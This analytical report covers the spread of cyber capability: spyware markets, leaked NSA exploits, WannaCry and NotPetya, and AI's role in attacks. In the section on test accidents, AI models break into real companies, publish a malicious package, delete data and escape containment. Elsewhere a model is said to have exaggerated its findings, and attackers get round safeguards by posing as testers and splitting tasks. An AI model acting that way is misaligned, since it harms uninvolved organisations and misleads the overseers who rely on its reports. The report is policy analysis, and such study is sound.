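The British count rose by twenty countries in three years, or about seven a year, compared with the four or five a year that founded cyber forces in Blessing's data. But both British figures are round numbers, and some of the twenty countries may have bought their tools before 2023 without British intelligence knowing. The figures are also running totals, so they don't fall when a government stops using spyware.

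News reports made the 2026 figure sound more alarming than it is. UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, which summarises a Politico story, refers to technologies for hacking into critical infrastructure, but most of the well-known products break into phones. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) argues that commercial tools have lowered the barrier to sophisticated attacks. That is true of secretly taking over an up-to-date iPhone, which few intelligence services could manage alone, but it doesn't mean that customers who buy these tools can also interfere with a power grid.

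### What the customer gets

Phones have several layers of protection, so taking one over usually requires a chain of exploits. The attacker also needs servers to deliver the spyware and receive the stolen data, and programmers to find a new way in whenever Apple or Google fixes a flaw. Spyware vendors sell all of this as one service, with training and technical support. The most expensive products are "zero-click", meaning they infect a phone without its owner opening anything.

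Spyware customers can need to do very little themselves. WhatsApp sued the Israeli company NSO Group for using its app to infect phones with NSO's Pegasus spyware. In filings that became public in 2024, WhatsApp's lawyers argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "install", and that NSO's system did the rest. The lawyers had a reason to stress NSO's role, but they based their description on sworn testimony from NSO employees.

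Of Smeets's five elements, the vendor supplies the exploits, toolset and infrastructure, as well as the most skilled people. The government supplies the targets and the staff to read the collected data. Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* describes a "pay-to-play" tier of states that have money but too few scientists and engineers. Many of the developers who work for them indirectly are veterans of the intelligence services of American allies, so the buyers benefit from training that another country provided.

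Spyware is affordable because many customers share the cost of each exploit. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 to spy on ten phones. If a vendor paid $6 million for an iPhone exploit and had 40 government customers, each customer's share would be $150,000. The vendor can sell the same exploit to many customers because hundreds of millions of people carry nearly identical phones. Malware designed to damage one refinery might have a single customer, who would have to pay the full cost. This fits Rid and McBurney's prediction about black markets.

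A government that relies on a vendor for its cyber capability can lose it suddenly. The Italian vendor Hacking Team had customers in 41 countries in 2015, when someone stole and published 400 gigabytes of its files. The company asked its customers to stop using the software. Many governments later switched to other vendors, so the overall setback to spying was temporary, but a government does not learn to build its own tools by switching vendors.

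Much cheaper spyware is also available. Feldstein and Kot describe a Pakistani hacking group that downloaded a free spying tool from GitHub, changed it slightly and used it against officials and activists. The group had to trick its victims into installing the tool. Such tools fail more often than Pegasus but cost almost nothing to replace.

### Prices, investors and restrictions

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who discover flaws, then resell them, mainly to governments. The prices brokers advertise have risen steeply. In 2015 Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2024 Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, was offering $5 million to $7 million. In August 2025 another Emirati company, Advanced Security Solutions, offered up to $20 million for a tool that could take over any smartphone through a text message.

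These are maximum offers, which brokers have a reason to advertise, and actual payments can be much smaller. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, admitted stealing eight exploit components from the company and selling them to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or about $160,000 per component, though the broker had promised him more. Still, a sevenfold rise in offers for similar iPhone exploits suggests that phones have become harder to break into or that more buyers are competing. Either would make it more expensive for a state to build its own spyware like Pegasus, and more attractive to use a product whose cost is shared with other customers.

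Among the cases that Google can trace, commercial vendors now use about as many newly discovered flaws, or zero-days, as all government espionage groups together. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google linked 18 of that year's zero-days to spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups. Decipher's *Google* (2026) notes that vendors had never before exceeded state groups. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* puts the firmly attributed cases at 15 for vendors and 12 for state groups. The vendors' lead of three is small, given that Google could not say who was behind 48 of the 90.

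*Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, maps 561 companies, investors and individuals in 46 countries that have taken part in the spyware market since 1992, up from 435 in the first edition. Only 43 of the 130 additions date from 2024, so most of the increase comes from better research. The count of American investors rose from 11 to 31 in a year. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* puts Israel second with 26 investors and Italy third with 12. These counts do not measure how much money each investor put in. Feldstein and Kot repeat an estimate that the industry's total sales exceed $12 billion, but the Atlantic Council found no rigorous source for it.

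Lawfare's *Good News* argues that American investment could give the United States more control over the industry. That is possible, but by early 2025 Washington had shown little sign of using such control. Around then, the American firm Integrity Partners invested in the Israeli vendor Candiru, which the US government had put on a trade blacklist in 2021. In October 2025 American investors bought NSO, which the government had also blacklisted in 2021. That month a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp but cut the punitive damages it owed from about $168 million to $4 million.

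Resellers make restrictions harder to enforce. Graham and colleagues identified ten in Mexico that sold Pegasus to government agencies, apparently under misleading contracts that hid the product and its maker. The Atlantic Council's March 2026 *Mythical Beasts* brief on intermediaries adds that resellers bundle spyware with training and adapt it to local conditions, and that some help customers run operations. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that export controls would have blocked some of these sales if they had been made directly.

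Sanctions have not stopped the main vendors. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025), in *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator*, reports that Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, kept exploiting zero-days after the United States sanctioned it. In Europe, victims who sue face years of litigation while governments invoke national security (Paganini, *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, 2026).

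The Pall Mall Process, a British and French diplomatic initiative, produced voluntary guidelines for commercial hacking firms in November 2026, but only 14 of the 43 governments present endorsed them, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Rights groups quoted in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) wanted stronger measures, such as mandatory switches for disabling tools that customers misuse.

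### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. It first tried to auction some of them but attracted almost no money. On 14 April 2017 it published a large set of tools for attacking Windows computers.

The most valuable leaked tool was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run software on another computer without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. The agency seems to have warned Microsoft once it knew it had lost the tool, because Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, a month before the tool was published.

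At least one state had copied some of the NSA's tools before they leaked in April 2017. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese espionage group was using versions of them by March 2016, and thought the group had probably captured them during an American attack on its computers. Copying a tool this way requires people who can detect a skilled intruder and reconstruct the tools used. After the leak, anyone with an internet connection and some skill could use EternalBlue.

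### What WannaCry and NotPetya gained from the leak

WannaCry spread so widely mainly because of the leaked exploit EternalBlue, which let it move between computers automatically. Symantec found nearly identical ransomware in a few small attacks between February and April 2017, but those versions spread with stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organisations. North Korea's hackers then added EternalBlue and code that searched for more vulnerable computers. The new version began to spread on 12 May and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

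A free exploit let the WannaCry attackers infect many computers, but their operation was badly designed and they could not control it. The victims were more or less random and paid only about $140,000, or roughly 70 cents per infected computer. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the malware checked before it ran.

Sandworm added much more of its own to NotPetya. It had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, and it released NotPetya through the program's updates on 27 June 2017. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, but it also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including computers that had Microsoft's fix.

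Sandworm aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and chose the day of the attack, but it could not limit the damage to Ukraine once the malware was released, because foreign companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

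Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Installing it stopped attackers from getting in through EternalBlue, so the leaked exploit became less useful as more organisations updated. Factories update their computers slowly, however, and some industrial sites remained exposed long after most offices had installed the fix. In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry shut down production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, after a supplier installed an infected machine. The leak gave many attackers an excellent tool for about a year and a less and less useful one after that, whereas the NSA had used it secretly for five years.

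Powerful tools still spread beyond their first users. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits. A spyware vendor's customer was using parts of it in early 2025. Suspected Russian spies had it by that summer, and criminals in China had it by the end of the year. Coruna did not work on phones with current software. People who update promptly are fairly safe from second-hand exploits, but many people delay their updates.

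### Project Raven

The United Arab Emirates hired experts as well as buying tools. In January 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence staff worked from a villa in Abu Dhabi, helping the Emirati government hack militants, but also rival governments, journalists and human rights activists. An American contractor, CyberPoint, ran the team at first, and the Emirati company DarkMatter took over in about 2016. According to Third Way's *What is Spyware and Why Should Policymakers Care?*, CyberPoint indirectly spied on Michelle Obama, then the American first lady, in 2015 by hacking the mother of Qatar's emir while the two women were exchanging emails.

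The Americans hired by the Emirates chose ways into a target's devices, found or bought the tools, and helped monitor the results. An Emirati colleague usually launched the attack, which was meant to protect the Americans legally. In 2016 the team acquired Karma, a tool that could extract data from an iPhone once an operator entered its number or an email address. The team used it on hundreds of people, until Apple's updates made it much less effective in 2017. The Emirates had hired experts to make up for its shortage of skill, but it still depended on a bought exploit that Apple could disable.

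Recruitment was fast and, for a rich state, cheap. Unlike North Korea, the Emirates did not have to wait for a school system to produce hackers. Reuters reported salaries of more than $200,000 a year. Assuming $400,000 per person to allow for housing and support, twenty recruits would cost $8 million a year, well below the roughly €25 million the Dutch command was spending.

It is harder to tell how much the Emiratis learned. Google includes the Emirates among the countries whose espionage groups used zero-days in 2025, so the state evidently kept or improved its capability after Raven became public. It might have trained its own operators, continued to hire foreigners, or bought the exploits. The American government has since made hiring more difficult. In 2021 three former Raven staff agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to avoid prosecution, and in 2022 Congress barred former intelligence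 employees from such work for 30 months after leaving.

### Has anyone sold sabotage?

Some commercial tools can tamper with a device as well as monitor it. The *Spyware Document Pool* from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, points out that spyware can delete or alter files and even plant evidence. A likely case comes from India, where forensic analysts working for the defence found that someone had used NetWire, a cheap remote-access program, to put incriminating letters on the laptop of the activist Rona Wilson before his arrest in 2018. Indian investigators dispute this. If the analysts are right, a bought tool had a precise and serious effect, but the attacker needed to understand only Wilson and his laptop.

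Attackers can also rent software or hire a hacker to disrupt a chosen company. Ransomware gangs rent their software to other criminals, and the attack on Colonial Pipeline's business systems used rented ransomware. In Liberia, an employee of one telephone company paid a British hacker, Daniel Kaye, $10,000 a month to attack a rival. In November 2016 his botnet disrupted internet access across much of the country. Kaye had built it with Mirai, malicious software whose creators had published the source code a few weeks earlier. A single hired hacker using published code could therefore disrupt a national network temporarily, but flooding it with traffic required no knowledge of how to damage equipment.

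In May 2017, hackers who may have been paid by a state planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the country's news agency. Four Arab states, including the United Arab Emirates, cut ties with Qatar soon afterwards. American officials told The Washington Post that the Emirates had arranged the hack, but they did not know whether it had used its own people or paid outsiders. The Emirates denied arranging it.

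Components of industrial attacks are also for sale. The Moscow company Gleg has sold collections of exploits for industrial control software since 2011, ostensibly for security testing. These exploits may get an attacker into a controller, but the attacker would still need engineers to work out which valve to close, when to close it, and how the plant's safety systems would respond.

The Russian contractor NTC Vulkan is the known company that came closest to selling sabotage. Files that journalists published in 2023 describe a training system it developed for the Russian military to rehearse attacks on railways and pipelines. Vulkan was therefore selling help with preparing sabotage, but to a state that already had its own hacking unit, Sandworm. Nothing in the files shows that it sold a finished attack or offered the system to a state without such a unit.

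Companies could be selling attacks on machinery in secret. The leaks from Hacking Team and i-Soon revealed a great deal of spying and no such attacks for sale, but two companies are a small sample, and neither specialised in industrial systems. The economics are better evidence against such sales, because a seller could not spread the cost of studying one plant across many customers, and after a destructive attack it would risk a much angrier response than NSO has faced.

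Hiring is the more plausible route. A government could recruit a few people who have taken part in real sabotage, much as the United Arab Emirates recruited former NSA staff, and they would bring unwritten knowledge that software doesn't contain. They would still need access to the target and time to study it. Few people have that experience, and most of them probably work for the United States, Israel or Russia, which have strong reasons to keep them.

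## What AI has changed so far in carrying out cyber operations

AI models can now do most of the technical work of an ordinary break-in, and both states and criminals used them this way in 2025 and 2026. The best-documented cases involve espionage and theft. There is much less evidence that AI helps anyone sabotage a particular plant, which was already the rarest and hardest kind of operation.

### Tests on simulated networks

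The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. One of its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step simulation of an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used brought roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

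In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, did much better than its predecessors. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It has since completed the industrial range as well, according to *10 Key Insights on AI Cyberattack Capabilities*.

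To finish all 32 steps three times in ten, the model would have to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time, if the steps were independent and equally hard (0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.96). But AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. If each step in a defended network carried a further 5 per cent risk that someone would notice and end the attack, the chance of finishing would fall from 30 to about 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.06). Nobody knows the real risk, so a score on a range can't be converted into a success rate against a real company.

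The industrial range comes closest to testing sabotage, but experts built it to be solvable, whereas the makers of Stuxnet had to find out for themselves how Natanz worked.

AI has also become good at writing exploits. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a more practical experiment from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was. The exploits lose much of their value once users install the update, but this may not matter to an attacker who can make a new one for each release.

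All these tests measure what a model can do alone, rather than uplift, the extra ability an actor gains from using AI. To measure uplift, researchers would have to ask some novices to attack a test network with a model's help and others without it. A model that stalls after 22 steps might save an experienced operator two days of work but still leave a novice stuck.

### What states and criminals have done with AI

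In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The hackers got around the model's training by claiming to be security testers and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

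If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In this case, however, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the roughly 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its claims. Outsiders cannot verify much of this account because Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own networks.

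Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wider range of attackers in more detail. One was a Russian espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. Other automated workflows registered web domains, set up servers and sent phishing emails. In July 2026 Microsoft had separately described how the group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and steered guests towards malware.

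Anthropic also describes criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective. In one case, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop reports that in another case, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to produce exploits.

The Russian group was highly skilled before it had AI, so its case mainly shows a gain in speed and volume. The criminals and students are better evidence that AI helps people who lack a state's resources. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases, and it can't observe what the same people would have managed without Claude. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) gives a less selective figure. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to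 March 2026, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The figure doesn't show how many of those tools worked.

Google can check some of these trends because it runs both an AI service and a business that investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved from using AI for ordinary office tasks to deploying malware that can change its behaviour during an attack. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid password. Google found it before the criminals could use it widely, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too. The same Google report found that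 North Korean hackers had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits.

### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Between January and September 2026, AI companies discovered that some of their models had attacked real organisations by accident. Anthropic has described four such incidents. In each, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

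In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

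Other developers have had similar accidents. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, discusses an OpenAI test agent that escaped its isolated environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Record reported in September that Google's Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5, but the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

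These accidents provide evidence that the simulated networks don't, because nobody had prepared a route for the models through the real systems. Each of Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours without a person directing the attack. The company found the first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, but that isn't a success rate, since it had not asked the models to attack anyone outside the exercise. McKerchar sees the OpenAI case mainly as a failure of containment, and thinks that long-established security practices still decide how such attacks end. Poor containment explains how the agent got out, but doesn't make its break-in at Hugging Face less impressive.

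The accidents should also worry any commander who needs precision. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it recreated the PyPI case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A criminal might accept that risk, but a Western cyber command that has to assure its lawyers that bystanders will be safe could hardly use such a tool without close supervision.

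### Which parts of a cyber force have become cheaper

AI has affected the five elements of Smeets's PETIO checklist very unevenly. In the people element, it has mainly replaced routine work by operators and developers. In the Chinese campaign, Claude also sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, a job that normally requires analysts and often linguists. The cases offer less evidence that AI has replaced the people who choose targets and judge whether a result is real. Mark Montgomery complained that American cyber forces lack "masters", and an agent that does an apprentice's work does not directly fix that shortage. It could even worsen it if fewer apprentices get the practice they need to become masters.

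Exploits have become much cheaper to develop when the attacker starts from a flaw someone else has found or fixed. The Firefox experiment is the clearest evidence. AI's effect on zero-days is less clear. Models can find them, but the one criminal example Google caught was of limited use without a stolen password. Smeets thinks known flaws are often as important to a military command as new ones, so cheaper exploits for known flaws still matter a lot.

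AI may have changed attackers' tools more than any other part of their operations. The Chinese hackers relied mainly on free security-testing tools and wrote software to connect them to Claude, so they needed little malware of their own. The Russian group automated the tedious job of replacing tools that defenders had learned to recognise. But a tool that no security product detects may still fail on an unfamiliar machine, and attackers still face the problem Dan Geer described of knowing what a tool will encounter inside the target.

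Servers and web domains were already cheap, and AI now helps attackers manage more of them. Google saw the Chinese group APT27 using Gemini to write software that seems to manage a network of relays for hiding where an attack comes from. AI helps less with the longer-lasting infrastructure that Smeets considers harder to copy. A model can compile a list of targets from public sources in an afternoon, but it can't supply years of secret access to foreign networks or the turbines and controllers for a realistic cyber range.

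The evidence is thinnest on how AI has changed the organisation of cyber operations. During the Chinese campaign, Claude wrote detailed records of each break-in, which let one operator take over from another. A very small group running several agents may also avoid some of the coordination problems of a large command. However, AI cannot remove restrictions on a command's authority, such as the Dutch Defence Cyber Command's lack of permission to enter foreign networks in peacetime.

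### A hundred thousand flaws and 1.4 per cent

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. A rival count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which means the number exploited also rose. The figures therefore do not show that AI has helped researchers far more than attackers.

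If the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. For illustration, at 1.4 per cent, about 670 of 48,150 flaws would be exploited, compared with about 1,400 of 100,222. CyberScoop reported that VulnCheck initially counted 422 exploited flaws for 2025, or 1 per cent, but such counts grow as investigators discover more attacks.

Other counts also show exploitation rising, but at different rates. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37 per cent. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025. At that pace the year's total would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing,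 but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google for growth of almost 100 per cent.

The share of published flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of how dangerous attackers are. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs and that researchers are examining open-source projects that few people had looked at before. If the extra flaws are mostly obscure, the exploited share can stay flat or fall while attackers become more dangerous.

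Attackers also need very few flaws. Microsoft published 1,415 vulnerability advisories in October 2026, by the count Hinton cites, and attackers had exploited only one of those flaws. But in 2017 the one flaw behind EternalBlue was enough to spread both WannaCry and NotPetya. How quickly attackers use a useful flaw may matter more than how many they use. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, and in February 2026 one group began exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups had joined in within seven days. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to turn published fixes into exploits with AI than to look for zero-days.

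Other good evidence is reassuring. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. Much of the AI-generated attack code shared online is worthless. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, found that the most common reason VulnCheck rejected a collection of supposed exploit code was that it contained no exploit code. If researchers find a flaw before attackers do and the maker fixes it in time, the lack of exploitation is a success for defenders.

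The 1.4 per cent figure can't show whether AI has lowered the barriers to cyber operations, because it leaves out most of what an operation involves. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password exploits no software flaw, and neither the number of published flaws nor the share exploited measures what intruders do once inside.

### Have agents replaced the scarce people?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state services and individual operators. If so, new cyber commands can increasingly rent the staff and tools they spent years trying to build. Recent cases support this for espionage and theft. Lone criminals and small groups attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic judges would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

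Even so, sabotage may not have become much easier. The documented campaigns mostly involved email, cloud services, databases and phones, which work much the same way everywhere and appear constantly in models' training data. An attack on a refinery still requires knowledge of that particular plant, rehearsal and direction. Having ten times as many operators would help little if they were all waiting for a spy to report which controllers the plant uses.

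The two views differ most on whether a model can learn about an unfamiliar target from stolen documents. The Russian campaign suggests that a model can help. The group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and needed only several days, presumably with Claude's help, to take it apart and work out the system's architecture, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. But Slayton found that plant engineers rely on unwritten knowledge, which a model cannot read.

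The first view seems right for spying, theft and the wiping of office networks. The second still fits a precise attack on one industrial plant, although part of the support for it is that no such AI-run attack has come to light. AI may make a difference soonest in the kind of attack Langner predicted in 2013, on many ordinary industrial sites with standard equipment. The attackers in Poland got into more than 30 energy sites but did not cut the power. A model might have supplied some of the engineering knowledge if they lacked it, but it would have made no difference if the sites' design prevented a blackout.

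One of Anthropic's criminal cases supports the same conclusion. Hackers who had broken into an energy company boasted that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Even if this was true, they would have needed access to the company's systems but little knowledge of electrical engineering, because the company had presumably built remote control into the chargers.

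### Who can use the best models

AI companies limit what attackers can do with their strongest models by vetting customers and blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic, for example, sells its top model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos. The models involved in Anthropic's test accidents ran without the usual safeguards, and the company found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

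Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, which suggests that the limits work at least partly, though it could have missed some. Attackers used its weaker models instead. Some lied about who they were, and one used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Google describes a trade in anonymous access to AI models, run through resellers and automatically created accounts.

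These controls don't apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that has released such a model can't withdraw it, ban a user or stop people from removing its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by the safety organisation SaferAI.

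Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. These estimates use different tests and models, so the higher figure in October does not mean the gap widened.

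Developers' own comparisons can make the lag look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but came behind both on a test of writing exploits. In August Z.ai offered the model only to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for cyber, so the restriction seems to have been brief.

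If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview by about November 2026. AISI cautions that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat that jump. If they do, cost will stop very few governments. An attempt at the 32-step range used up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), which AISI priced at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000, about half of what Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure for its 2016 campaign. The cheapest model also did not get as far, so the models may differ less in price per successful attack than these figures suggest.

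### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. They can give a model their source code and network plans, which an attacker would have to steal, and they don't have to hide. In one AISI experiment, a model searched a cloud system for weaknesses and, for under £150, found a five-step route that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. Engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used AI to find and fix hundreds of problems in a single release cycle.

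Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders with access to the closed models a head start of a few months. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge in discoveries of flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. If they are right, heavy patching could make widely used software considerably safer, though programmers will keep writing code with new flaws.

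People are the main constraint. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that AI can find flaws faster than analysts can verify and fix them, and estimates that teams that maintain code face roughly twice as much work. The Firefox experiment also shows that publishing a fix gives attackers the information they need to exploit everyone who has not yet installed it.

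Industrial sites are the worst placed to keep up with attackers because their updates are slow. According to Smeets, their vendors took about 150 days to fix a flaw even before the current surge, while the six groups that exploited BeyondTrust's software needed at most a week.

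## What the cyber record implies for the spread of AI-enabled destructive means

The cyber record suggests that many more governments and groups will acquire AI-enabled weapons than will be able to do great harm with them, at least at first. Cyber forces and commercial hacking tools have spread to dozens of states, but outside observers attribute repeated destructive attacks to only seven. Restraint explains part of the gap, and a shortage of skilled people and working organisations seems to explain much of the rest.

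Offensive cyber tools and institutions spread quickly, but the skill to use them spreads slowly because people learn it by practice and pass it on in person. AI-enabled weapons also take skill to use, so the cyber record suggests that serious users will appear years after the tools do. Studies of nuclear and biological weapons support the claim that skill spreads slowly. But the prediction assumes that the skill will still have to come from people, which is doubtful because an AI model may contain it.

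### Why blueprints were not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study that became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 expected bomb design to be a fairly small job, and their first staffing plan had 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because the practical engineering was much harder than they had expected.

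Countries that copied the American bomb had to repeat much of the work. Soviet scientists had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had been at Los Alamos. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers then needed several years to master.

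Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the closest parallel to a state trying to buy a new technology. From the mid-1970s Iraq collected published research, acquired weapons-related computer programs and bought specialised machines from Western companies. By 1991 it had neither a finished bomb design nor enough enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise its lack of skilled people, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also forced the programme onto a harder route.

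These histories don't show how many years the missing skill added, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Most of the programmes also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, an enormous industrial task, and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. Design alone may be easier. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded on paper, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. An organisation that has built one difficult weapon is also evidently well placed to build the next. The second step, from atomic to hydrogen bombs, was quicker than the first, and three of the four countries that followed the United States in taking it did so faster than the Americans had.

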